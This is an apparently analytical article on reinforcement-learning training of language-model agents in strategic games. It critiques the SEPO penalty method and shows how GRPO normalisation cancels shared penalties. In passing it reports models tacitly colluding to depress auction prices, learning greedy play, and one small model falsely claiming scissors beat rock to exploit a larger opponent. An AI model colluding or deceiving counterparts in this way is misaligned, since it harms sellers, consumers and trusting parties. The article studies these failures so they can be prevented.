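# Training language-model agents to avoid exploitation, collusion and external costs in strategic games

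## The games, and how language models are trained to play them

A language model can act as a player in a strategic setting, where its result depends on what other players do. It can bid in an auction, negotiate or play cards. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many times and each update makes the choices that scored well more likely. If the score counts only the model's own payoff, the model may learn to exploit weaker players, avoid competing with its rivals or push costs onto people outside the game. It may also remain easy for others to exploit. One remedy is to change the score. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) presents the fullest published version of this idea, a method called SEPO that subtracts penalties for exploitability, collusion risk and external cost from the payoff.

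Their opening illustration has two purchasing agents, working for different organisations, that meet repeatedly on a digital marketplace. Without being told to coordinate, they settle into a pattern of prices that benefits their employers at the expense of consumers further down the chain. The case is hypothetical, but experiments have produced similar behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two simple learning programs bid against each other for an item worth 1 to each of them, in a thousand runs of a million auctions each. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid. Theory for a single auction predicts that both will bid 0.95, the highest permitted bid below 1. The programs' bids fell to an average of 0.24, which reduced the seller's revenue. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*,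 report a similar result in such auctions for language models whose instructions asked for long-run profit and did not suggest collusion.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies pooled purchasing as neutral when it only makes procurement more efficient, and as collusion when coordination leaves retail prices higher than independent competition would. Its agents' joint orders do not amount to a buyers' cartel because the agents are tiny customers of suppliers that serve thousands, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz's two programs were the whole market.

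### Payoffs and equilibria in the four games

A payoff is the number of points a player receives from an outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. In a single round, it is always to defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

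SEPO uses an eight-round version, in which players can reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 24 points each. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for seven rounds and defect in the last, when the opponent can no longer respond, which earns 26. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore not in equilibrium when they know which round is last. Once both expect defection in round eight, neither has a reason to cooperate in round seven, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that mutual defection is the equilibrium of their finite game and use tit-for-tat as a behavioural benchmark instead.

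In the auction, two bidders submit sealed bids in each of six rounds. Each privately values the item at 2 or 4, with equal chance, and bids 1, 2 or 3. The higher bidder wins and earns the value minus the bid, the loser earns nothing, and a tie splits the result. A calculation that assumes the two values are independent shows how bidders can gain at the seller's expense. In one equilibrium of a single round, a bidder who values the item at 2 bids 1, and a bidder who values it at 4 bids 2. Each bidder then expects 0.875 points and the seller expects 1.75. If both instead bid 1 whatever their values, each bidder expects 1 point and the seller also expects 1, a loss of 0.75 for the seller. The bidders together gain only 0.25 of that. The other 0.5 is lost because in a tie the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

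This arrangement would not hold in a single round, because a bidder with a value of 4 does better by raising its bid to 2. But if the auctions repeat indefinitely and the bidders care enough about later rounds, the threat of higher bids in future can keep bids low, and low bidding is then also an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no *player* would gain by changing its own strategy. The seller is not a player here, and neither are the consumers in the purchasing example, so a cartel can be stable even though it harms them. Arumugam and colleagues give this as the reason for not relying on equilibrium training alone.

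Negotiation has two versions, both four rounds long. In the simpler one, the players divide ten units by each demanding a whole number from 1 to 9. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded; otherwise both get nothing. The best response to a known demand is to ask for whatever is left. So 5 and 5 is an equilibrium, but so is 8 and 2, even though the player who gets 2 does badly.

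The other version follows GTBench, a benchmark that tests language models in strategic games. The players divide books, hats and balls, with between one and four of each, and each player has private values for the three types that add up to 10. A demand now lists a quantity of each type, and a deal goes through only if the two demands together don't exceed the supply of any type. Because the players can value the types differently, some divisions are better for both than an even split. Suppose there are two books and two hats, and one player values a book at 6 and a hat at 2, while the other values a book at 2 and a hat at 6. Each player gets 8 points from these items if they split each type evenly, but 12 if each takes the type it prefers.

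All of these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly clash. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, single out social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has a short-term reason to act selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Kuhn Poker, by contrast, is a zero-sum game, so one player wins exactly what the other loses. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player passes or bets another chip. If the first player passes, the second may pass or bet. A player facing a bet must either call, by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. In SEPO, each episode consists of six hands.

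A predictable player loses money at this game. If a player bets only with the king, the opponent can safely fold the queen every time, so an equilibrium strategy sometimes bluffs by betting the jack, with a fixed probability. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy also guarantees a minimum expected payoff, whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in mixed-motive games. *Safe Equilibrium*, a game-theory paper, notes that a player who follows a Nash equilibrium may earn extremely little when the others are irrational or follow a different equilibrium. In the ten-unit negotiation, for example, if one player demands 5 and the other demands 8, both get nothing.

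### Text in, an action word out

At each turn, a program gives the language model a text description of the rules, the moves so far and whatever the player privately knows, and the model replies with a move, often after some reasoning. In SEPO the move is a word from a set such as COOPERATE/DEFECT, LOW/MEDIUM/HIGH or BET/PASS/CALL/FOLD; in negotiation it is a number or a list of three. Fish and colleagues' auction prompt gives the item's value, the results of up to 100 earlier rounds and notes the model left for itself, and it ends with a line for the chosen bid, "just the number, nothing else". The model's policy is the rule that turns any such description into a move.

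Models sometimes fail to produce a legal move. This happened in 3 to 9% of rounds in SEPO's games, and the software then asked for a final action and took the legal option the model gave the highest probability. The wording of prompts can also make strategy harder to measure. Piche and colleagues removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma from their prompts and relabelled the moves A and B, because a model has probably read a lot about the game and might repeat what it has read instead of playing.

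### Warm-start, rollouts and the group average

SEPO begins with two small open models, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 E4B-it and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B, and gives each a supervised warm-start, which means fine-tuning on example games before any reinforcement learning. Scripted strategies generated roughly 32,000 examples, each pairing a game history with a short templated explanation and a move. Of the prisoner's dilemma games, 33% came from tit-for-tat, 27% from constant defection, and 22% from a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the words in the examples, so payoffs affect it only through the choice of strategies to imitate. A model that has copied its examples well also tends to give the same answer each time, which leaves few different answers for reinforcement learning to compare.

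In that next stage the model plays rollouts, sampled playthroughs of a game, and a policy-gradient method changes its weights according to the results. For a move *a* in a situation *s*, the update follows

A · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the move and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights so that this probability rises. A is the advantage, how much better the rollout or move scored than its comparison group. A positive advantage makes the move more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

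Methods differ in what they compare a score with. Earlier methods commonly used a prediction of the score from a second network, often as large as the model being trained. Shao and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

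The same calculation works for games. In one example, four rollouts of the eight-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat have an average payoff of 20 and a standard deviation of about 5.48.

| The model's play | Payoff | Minus the average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates seven times, then defects | 26 | +6 | +1.10 |
| Cooperates throughout | 24 | +4 | +0.73 |
| Cooperates three times, then defects | 18 | −2 | −0.37 |
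| Defects throughout | 12 | −8 | −1.46 |

Training reinforces the game with the last-round betrayal most strongly. The calculation doesn't include tit-for-tat's total in that game, which was 21 points instead of 24. Anything that is the same for all four rollouts also has no effect on the result. Subtracting 10 points from every payoff leaves the last column unchanged, which is a serious problem when the 10 points are a penalty.

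The group has to be large enough for the comparison to be informative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than related methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The mathematics experiments used 64 samples per prompt. SEPO's main text gives two rollouts per opponent, but its table of settings gives four. With only two, the better rollout gets an advantage of +1 and the worse gets −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. If they tie, both get 0.

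Games pose another problem for the method, because two rollouts no longer share a prompt after the first differing move. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) therefore treats whole playthroughs as the group and scores each by its final result. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) does much the same, and adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which helps to preserve its language and the format of its moves. A single score per game doesn't distinguish between moves. In the table's first row, all eight moves would receive +1.10, although that game differs from the second only in its last move. SEPO instead compares rollouts round by round. Piche and colleagues group games that share a random seed, so that luck in the deal is not mistaken for skill, and credit each turn with the payoffs that follow it.

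A player's best strategy depends as much on the opponent as on the payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, a player does well by cooperating for a long time. But when Piche and colleagues trained models from several families against copies of themselves, with each player's own payoff as the only reward, all of them learned to play greedily in the prisoner's dilemma and in two negotiation games.

### Four failures to keep apart

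A policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than equilibrium play would allow. In the eight-round prisoner's dilemma, a player that always cooperates gives an opponent that always defects 40 points and gets none itself, whereas the opponent would get 8 under equilibrium play. A player that always defects gives its opponent at most 8, so its exploitability is zero.

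When those two players meet, however, the unexploitable one collects the 40. It exploits the other, meaning it takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes or goodwill. Training on payoff alone can teach a model to do this to much larger models. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, run at low reasoning effort, in a game where hands of rock, paper or scissors decide who values a pile of coins more. The small model's reward rose while the large one's fell. In some games the small model claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

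Arumugam and colleagues list exploiting weaker opponents among the failures that SEPO should prevent. But their exploitability penalty measures how much scripted adversaries gain over the agent, not how much the agent gains over others. A model could therefore reduce that penalty to zero and still exploit opponents who trust it.

In collusion, two or more players restrain competition for joint gain at an outsider's expense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tacit collusion, in which agents converge on a strategy without talking, only by observing each other's actions. Economists usually also look for enforcement, a response from the rival that makes deviation unprofitable. Low bids alone do not prove enforcement, because the bids of Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs fell even though the programs did not condition them on what the rival had just done.

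An external cost is harm that an agent causes but its own payoff does not include. An agent can cause it without a partner. In SEPO's auction, a bidder who values the item at 2 can bid 3 and beat a rival who values it at 4 but has bid 2. The winner loses 1 point, and its payoff does not include the 2 points that the rival would otherwise have earned.

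## The objective: payoff minus three penalties

Of these four failures, exploiting others is the only one that SEPO does not penalise. Training aims to maximise

J = u − λe·e − λc·c − λx·x,

where u is the agent's average payoff, e estimates its exploitability, c its collusion risk and x the external cost of its actions. Each λ is a penalty weight, the number that sets how much payoff one unit of a penalty is worth. With λe at 2, for example, an agent has to earn two more points to make up for one more unit of e.

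Arumugam and colleagues measure u and e in the points of the game, which in Kuhn Poker are chips. They estimate e with the exploit pool, a fixed set of scripted adversaries. For each adversary they work out how many more points it earned than the agent, and then they average over the pool:

e = average over the exploit pool of (adversary's payoff − agent's payoff).

Several models have a reported e of exactly zero, even in Kuhn Poker, where the cards are random, so the calculation probably counts a negative gap as zero. The collusion term c comes from games against a separate collusive pool. The result tables have no column for c, so readers can't tell whether training reduced collusion risk. The external cost x is defined separately for each game, and its reported values range from about 0.15 to 0.70.

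The scale of e is sometimes unclear too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reported e for the untrained Qwen model is 5.000. The exploit pool there has one adversary that always defects, which can gain at most 5 points a round over the agent, and one that apparently defects every other round, which can gain at most 2.5, so the average across the two can't exceed 3.75 a round. The figure makes more sense as a total over eight rounds, but the payoff beside it is per round.

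The study's summary measure, the safety score, is the same formula applied to the finished model. Some published scores do not match the published values of their components. In Kuhn Poker, λc and λx are zero, and Gemma 4 has a payoff of 0.000 and an e of 0.000 after its warm-start, so its score should be zero, but the published score is −0.931.

### Three pools of opponents

Games against the training pool supply u, games against the exploit pool supply e, and games against the collusive pool supply c. All the opponents are short scripts. The numbers in brackets are demands out of ten.

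| Game | Training pool | Exploit pool | Collusive pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, Mixed, GrimTrigger | AlwaysDefect, AltD | AlwaysCooperate |
| Auction | Truthful, Conservative, Shaded, Adaptive | Aggressive | CollusiveLow |
| Negotiation, ten units | FairSplit (5), Balanced (6), Concede, Hardball (8) | Selfish (7), Hardball (8) | FairSplit (5) |
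| Negotiation, GTBench | FairNeg, TFT-Neg, ConcedeNeg | GreedyNeg, HardballNeg | FairNeg |
| Kuhn Poker | NashApprox, TightP, LooseA | NashApprox, AlwaysBet | none |

The exploit pools are very small. In the auction, e depends on a single script that always bids 3. When this script wins, it gains 1 point if it values the item at 4 and loses 1 point if it values the item at 2. Both values are equally likely, so the script gains nothing on average, whatever the agent does. The script is therefore a weak test of whether anyone could exploit the agent.

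Arumugam and colleagues describe the three pools as disjoint, but in three of the five games they list at least one strategy in two pools. The training and exploit pools share Hardball in the ten-unit negotiation and NashApprox in Kuhn Poker. The training and collusive pools share the fair splitter in each negotiation game.

These overlaps can make the terms conflict. The agent's best response to Hardball is to demand the remaining 2 units. Since u averages over four training opponents, this deal adds 0.5 to u if each opponent has equal weight. It also adds 3 to e, because Hardball earns 6 points more than the agent and the exploit pool has two members. If λe is above one sixth, the agent scores better by refusing the deal, which leaves both players with nothing.

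The fair splitter's role is even stranger. It supplied 32% of the warm-start examples for the ten-unit negotiation, so the model first learns to imitate it, then earns payoff by reaching deals with it, and also faces it as the partner that is supposed to reveal collusion. NashApprox, a script that approximates equilibrium play, supplied 45% of the Kuhn Poker examples. It is also an odd choice for the exploit pool, since an equilibrium strategy protects the player using it and does not adapt to an opponent's mistakes.

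### Cooperation counted as collusion, exploitation not counted

In the prisoner's dilemma, the collusive partner cooperates in every round. The agent's cooperation with it harms nobody outside the game, so it is not collusion in the economic sense. The partner also never reacts to a defection, so a calculation based on games with it can't detect enforcement.

What this calculation detects depends on whose payoff it counts. Suppose c rises with the joint payoff. The two players together earn 6 points a round if the agent cooperates and 5 if it defects, so the penalty is largest for mutual cooperation, which is how tit-for-tat, SEPO's own benchmark, plays against this partner. The agent can reduce the penalty only by defecting against a partner who never defects. If c instead rises with the agent's own payoff, it discourages that defection, which earns the agent 5 points instead of 3. This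 would be useful, but as a penalty on exploiting others.

A penalty of that kind already existed. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained agents with a reward that economists had proposed to explain why people care about fairness. For two players, it is

U = r − α·max(r′ − r, 0) − β·max(r − r′, 0),

where r is the player's own payoff and r′ is the other player's. The α term is a penalty for earning less than the other player, and the β term is a penalty for earning more. SEPO's e closely resembles the α term, applied only to games with the exploit pool. Nothing in SEPO corresponds to β.

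In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the missing term could make cooperation the better choice against a cooperator. Defecting earns 5 points and leaves the other player with 0, so its value is 5 − 5β. Cooperating earns each player 3 points and incurs no penalty, so it is better whenever β is above 0.4, whatever the value of α. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at only 0.05, but their games were quite different. Five agents gathered apples over many steps and could fine each other, so agents that disliked falling behind could punish those who took too much. In the game where agents had to clean up a shared water supply, only the β term helped.

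SEPO's payoff term rewards exploitation whenever a training opponent is weak enough to allow it. Arumugam and colleagues report a metric from GTBench, normalised relative advantage, which divides the difference between the agent's and the opponents' payoffs by the sum of those payoffs. An agent can raise this metric by taking more from its opponents, and they treat a higher value as better. The external-cost term could offset some of the reward for exploitation in games where it counts the opponent's losses, but its weight is zero in Kuhn Poker.

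### Links to equilibrium theory and taxation

Arumugam and colleagues link e to Nash equilibrium, c to correlated equilibrium and x to a Pigouvian tax.

For e, there is a solid theory to draw on. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, define the exploitability of a policy π as the opponent's gain from switching to a best response:

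exploitability = max over π′ of v(π′, π) − v(π₀, π),

where π₀ is the opponent's present strategy and v is the opponent's expected payoff. At a Nash equilibrium this gain is zero for both players. Exploitability descent computes a new best response to each player's policy at every step, then adjusts the policy to do better against it. Lockhart and colleagues prove that versions of this method approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games when the policy is a table of probabilities. Among SEPO's games, only Kuhn Poker is zero-sum, and a language model is not such a table.

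SEPO also replaces the best response with one or two fixed scripted opponents. If e is zero, those opponents gained no advantage, but another might. The link to Nash equilibrium therefore requires at least a pool that spans the possible adversaries. Even that would not be enough while e is an average, because one adversary's large win would barely change it if most of the others won nothing.

The other difference from the standard definition, which a larger pool would not fix, is that SEPO compares the adversary's payoff with the agent's, while Lockhart and colleagues compare it with what the same adversary earns from its present strategy. In the ten-unit negotiation, demands of 8 and 2 are a Nash equilibrium, yet e counts the gap of 6 points. An agent that always demands 9 never reaches a deal with Selfish or Hardball, so everyone gets nothing and e is zero, even though demanding 9 is a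 very poor response to either of them. Arumugam and colleagues say the untrained Gemma 4 demands whatever its opponent leaves, which should give an e of about 5 against these two adversaries, but they report zero.

The link between c and correlated equilibrium is looser. In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their moves on signals from a common source, and no player gains by ignoring its signal while the others follow theirs. For example, a driver who sees a red light does better to stop, given that the cross traffic has green. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, since players can ignore the signals. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that rational players who start from the same beliefs, and whose rationality is common knowledge, will always produce a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray (2024) note that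 this result does not depend on Nash equilibrium.

Correlated equilibrium is thus broad enough to include ordinary competition. Hagan (2026), in *Extensive-Form Regret Minimization for Negotiation Games*, treats it as the natural solution concept for negotiation, where coordination is often what the players want. Collusion is the subset of correlated equilibria in which the players' gain comes from an outsider's loss. To measure collusion, c would have to include that loss, but the definition of correlated equilibrium covers only the players.

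A Pigouvian tax charges whoever causes harm an amount equal to the damage. A factory that pays for its pollution will keep producing only where the goods are worth more than the damage, so the tax doesn't necessarily reduce pollution to zero. SEPO's λx·x has the same form, but it has the same effect only if it equals the harm in payoff points. In the auction example, the winner's overbid lowers its rival's payoff by 2 points, so the right charge is 2. A larger charge would also discourage actions that do more good than harm, and a smaller one would leave some harmful actions profitable. The calculation also has to include everyone affected, such as a seller who isn't a player.

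Researchers had changed agents' rewards to improve their social behaviour long before SEPO. Besides the work on inequity aversion, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for influencing others. They calculated how far an agent's move shifted another agent's choice of action, compared with the average over moves the first agent could have made instead. The bonus raised the group's total reward in two apple-gathering games, but Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can also be uncooperative. For example, an agent can use a threat to stop a rival from competing. In safe reinforcement learning, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses an alternative to penalties. It maximises reward while keeping each expected cost below a fixed limit, and *CSPO* (2026) still starts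 from the same formulation. A limit lets developers decide how much harm to allow, whereas under SEPO's penalties the amount depends on how much the agent can gain from harm compared with what the penalty deducts.

### Models, data and training runs

Arumugam and colleagues trained Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that training changes while the original weights stay fixed. A higher rank means more trainable weights. The adapters had rank 32 in the supervised warm-start and rank 16 in reinforcement learning.

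The count of roughly 32,000 warm-start examples covers only the prisoner's dilemma, the auction and the ten-unit negotiation. Kuhn Poker adds 8,000. For the GTBench negotiation, one passage gives about 8,000, but the table of dataset sizes gives 4,000, which matches the generation settings of four rounds, 200 episodes and five opponents. Using the 4,000 figure, the total is just under 44,000, of which 35,190 were for training and the rest for validation. However, the generation settings give only about 24,000 examples for the first three games, rather than 32,000.

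Reinforcement learning ran for 100 steps. Gemma 4 trained on each game separately, while Qwen trained on several games in one run and on Kuhn Poker in another, so differences between the two models may partly reflect how their training was split. Training also penalised drift from a reference model, twice as strongly in Kuhn Poker as elsewhere. Arumugam and colleagues describe this reference as the base model with its adapters switched off. If they mean the original model and not the warm-started one, the drift penalty by itself would pull the agent back towards its behaviour before the warm-start.

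For evaluation, each model played 20 episodes against every opponent, so e is based on 40 episodes in most games and 20 in the auction. Arumugam and colleagues also define a robustness metric, the agent's payoff against opponents unlike those in training, but do not report it in their result tables. They compare the original model, the warm-started model and the best SEPO checkpoint, but not a model trained with the same reinforcement learning on payoff alone.

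## How a penalty reaches the model's weights

A payoff-only comparison would also help to show whether the penalties influenced training at all. In the formulas that Arumugam and colleagues print, the penalties have no influence because of how GRPO turns rewards into updates.

### From auxiliary games to an update

SEPO first estimates the penalties in auxiliary games against its scripted opponents. The settings specify a refresh every five steps, or sooner if the model has drifted too far, so training probably reuses the same estimates between refreshes.

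The model then plays its rollouts against the training opponents. In round t, rollout i earns a payoff u and receives the reward

r(i,t) = u(i,t) − P, with P = λe·e + λc·c + λx·x.

GRPO's calculation then runs within each round:

A(i,t) = (r(i,t) − mean of r in round t) / (standard deviation of r in round t).

This advantage applies to the words the model wrote in that round. For each word, training minimises the loss

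−min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A) + β·drift.

Here ρ is the word's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that played the rollout. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2 so that a few lucky games can't change the model too much at once. If a word had a probability of 0.5, the first part of the loss stops raising it at 0.6 when the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it at 0.4 when the advantage is negative.

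SEPO's drift penalty sets β to 0.1, or 0.2 in Kuhn Poker. The usual measure of drift, the KL divergence, averages the difference between the log probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. For a single word, this difference can be positive or negative, and SEPO penalizes only differences of one sign. The penalty does not measure how the agent treats its opponents.

The penalties enter this procedure only through the reward, as a plain number. The update does not calculate how e would change if the weights changed, so a penalty can affect the weights only by raising the advantage of some moves relative to others.

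### A shared penalty cancels

In the printed formulas, P is the same for every rollout in the group. Subtracting it from every reward also lowers the group's average by P, so

(u − P) − (mean u − P) = u − mean u.

The standard deviation also stays the same, because shifting all the rewards by the same amount does not change the distances between them. The advantages are therefore exactly those of payoff-only training, whatever the values of λe, λc and λx.

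For example, suppose two rollouts each play the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and cooperate until the last round. In that round, one defects and earns 5, and the other cooperates and earns 3.

| Penalty (defector, cooperator) | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 3 | 4 | 1 | +1 and −1 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 and −1 |
| 2.4 and 0 | 2.6 and 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −1 and +1 |

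A shared penalty of 2 removes 40% of the defector's reward and two thirds of the cooperator's, but training still reinforces the defection exactly as before. The penalties in the last row differ between the rollouts and reverse the update. A penalty of 0.8 for each point the opponent loses could produce them, since tit-for-tat loses 3 points from the defection.

Arumugam and colleagues discuss the cancellation in an appendix, where they say that normalising round by round prevents it. But the example already compares rollouts within a single round, and the shared penalty cancels there too. Normalising by round changes which payoffs GRPO compares, but the penalty still cancels if all rollouts have the same P in any given round, even if P changes from one round to the next.

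If the software followed the printed formulas, SEPO trained the model only on payoffs and a drift penalty. The other penalties could still have affected the published results through the choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model selected as best. Choosing a checkpoint by its safety score favours versions that happen to have low penalties, even if those penalties influenced none of the updates.

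### The penalty has to depend on the moves

The same appendix's second explanation is that SEPO samples opponents separately for each rollout, so the exploitability estimate varies across the group. This would prevent the exact cancellation, but it would not be enough to teach the model anything about exploitability.

All the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so they all have the same exploitability. If each rollout has its own auxiliary games, the estimates of e will differ by chance. One rollout's games may have had a harsher adversary, or the model may have sampled a worse move in them. Neither is connected to the moves in the rollout whose reward the penalty lowers.

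A short calculation makes this precise. The probabilities of all possible moves in a situation add up to 1, however the weights change, so

average of ∇ log π(a | s) = sum over a of π(a | s)·∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

If a penalty is independent of the move, it contributes nothing to a policy-gradient update on average. Its average contribution is the average penalty multiplied by the average gradient of the move's log-probability, which is zero. A constant penalty is the simplest case. A random penalty also averages out, but it adds noise to the updates.

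Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random noise in the penalty can change the average size of the push towards an action, but it doesn't favour either cooperation or defection. Suppose that, in the example above, each rollout has an independent 50% chance of receiving a penalty of 2.4 and otherwise receives none. The defector has the higher reward in three of the four equally likely cases, so its advantage is +1 in those cases. Its advantage is −1 only when it alone is penalised. The average is +0.5, so the random penalty halves the push towards defection, but it would also halve a push towards cooperation.

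One way to make the exploitability penalty work is to credit the moves the model plays *against the adversary*. When the adversary's own strategy is fixed, the gradient of e is

∇e = average over exploit-pool games of (adversary's payoff − agent's payoff) · Σ ∇ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the agent's moves in that game. The auxiliary games then become training games. Suppose the agent plays twice against AlwaysDefect. If it cooperates for all eight rounds, the adversary finishes 40 points ahead. If it cooperates once and then defects, the adversary finishes only 5 points ahead. Comparing these two games lowers the probability of the trusting moves and raises that of the defensive ones. The adversary has to be the same in both games, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure which opponent the agent drew.

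If the reward in these games consists only of −λe times the adversary's lead, GRPO cancels λe when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For example, if the adversary leads by 40 in one game and 5 in another, the rewards are −40 and −5 with a weight of 1, and −400 and −50 with a weight of 10, but the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases. Developers would have to multiply by λe after normalising for the weight to affect the advantages.

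The simpler way to penalize harm is to score the same trajectory that earned the payoff, as the penalty of 0.8 per point of the opponent's loss does. This needs no auxiliary games, and it lowers the reward of the rollout that caused the harm. Exploitability is harder to score this way, because a game against tit-for-tat contains little evidence of what AlwaysDefect would have gained.

### Combining a payoff with penalties that differ

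Even when the penalties differ between rollouts, GRPO can distort their influence. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out the weight that each part of a reward effectively has if training adds up the parts before normalising. For a cost C with weight λ, it is

effective weight = λ · (standard deviation of C) / (standard deviation of the total reward).

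SEPO's cancellation is a special case of this formula. A penalty that is the same for all rollouts has a standard deviation of zero, so its effective weight is zero no matter how large λ is.

In the example, the opponent's loss is 3 in one rollout and 0 in the other, so its standard deviation is 1.5. The total rewards are 2.6 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The opponent's loss therefore has an effective weight of 0.8 × 1.5 / 0.2 = 6. The payoff has a standard deviation of 1, so its effective weight is 1 / 0.2 = 5. The defector's advantage is 5 − 6 = −1, as in the table.

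With a charge of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the rewards would be 3.2 and 3, and the advantages would be +1 and −1, the same as with no penalty. In a group of two, the charge has no effect below two thirds of a point per point of harm, and above that it reverses the update completely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of information for two rollouts and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of ±0.7071. These are not ±1 because the paper uses the sample standard deviation.

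Larger groups preserve more of the differences, but the update still depends only on the total reward. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish rollouts whose weighted rewards add up to the same number. An agent that earns 5 points and incurs a penalty of 2 receives the same advantage as one that earns 3 and has no penalty.

Differences in scale between the parts cause another difficulty. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares two ways of normalising with the same prompts, rollouts and optimiser, and explains why the part with the larger variance dominates if the parts are added before normalising. In SEPO's GTBench negotiation, Gemma 4's average payoff is between 6 and 11 points, while its external cost is between 0.56 and 0.70. If payoffs also vary much more than external costs from one rollout to the next, the external cost will have little influence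 unless λx is large.

Girgis and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both propose normalising each part of the reward separately, multiplying it by its weight and then adding the results. Girgis and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery, with a limit of 1% on each violation. Learning was more stable than when they added the rewards before normalising. Liu and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of not dividing by the standard deviation, in a task that required a model to call software tools correctly and in a set format. A model trained this way learned to make correct calls but failed to converge on the format, while separate normalisation improved both.

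A shared penalty still has no effect under separate normalisation, because its difference from the group average is still zero. Separate normalisation also changes what λ means. In the example, the defector's payoff and harm both normalise to +1, so its combined advantage is 1 − λ. At λ = 0.8 this is +0.2, and training still favours defection. At λ = 1, the rate a Pigouvian tax would require, adding the penalty to the payoff before normalising gives rewards of 2 for defection and 3 for cooperation, so training favours cooperation. Normalising separately gives both moves an advantage of zero, and would do the same if the harm were 6 points instead of 3.

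Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective. This matters less for them because each of their weights rises while the agent exceeds the corresponding limit and falls while the agent stays below it, so the weights are not prices. SEPO's weights are fixed, and the comparison with a tax depends on λ remaining an exchange rate between harm and payoff. To keep λ an exchange rate, it would be better to add payoff and harm in the same units first, and to use groups large enough for the size of the differences to matter.

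### Which round gets the credit

Normalising by round doesn't preserve a shared penalty, but it avoids giving every move in a game the same advantage, which *ProAS* (2026) calls "the dilemma of uniform credit assignment". *Drowning in Routine* (2026) makes the related point that routine turns add noise to the update but nothing useful.

SEPO's solution creates a different problem if each round's reward includes only that round's payoff, as the notation suggests. Suppose one rollout cooperates throughout against tit-for-tat, while another defects in the first round and then cooperates.

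| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 to 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 each | 24 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 5 | 0 | 3 each | 23 |

The early defection loses a point overall, but it earns 5 instead of 3 in round 1, so its advantage there is +1 and training reinforces it. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round 2, just as the agent returns to cooperation, so the cooperative move receives the −1. In this case, a method meant to teach reciprocity would reinforce defection and discourage the return to cooperation.

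Piche and colleagues avoid the first of these errors by crediting a move with everything the agent earns from that round onwards. For game k in a group of K games, the advantage in round t is

A(k,t) = G(k,t) − average of G(m,t) over the other K − 1 games,

where G is the sum of the payoffs from round t to the end, with later payoffs counting somewhat less. Without that discount, the early defection has an advantage of 23 − 24 = −1. With it, the advantage is still negative as long as a point in the next round is worth more than two thirds of a point now, because the defector gains 2 points and then loses 3.

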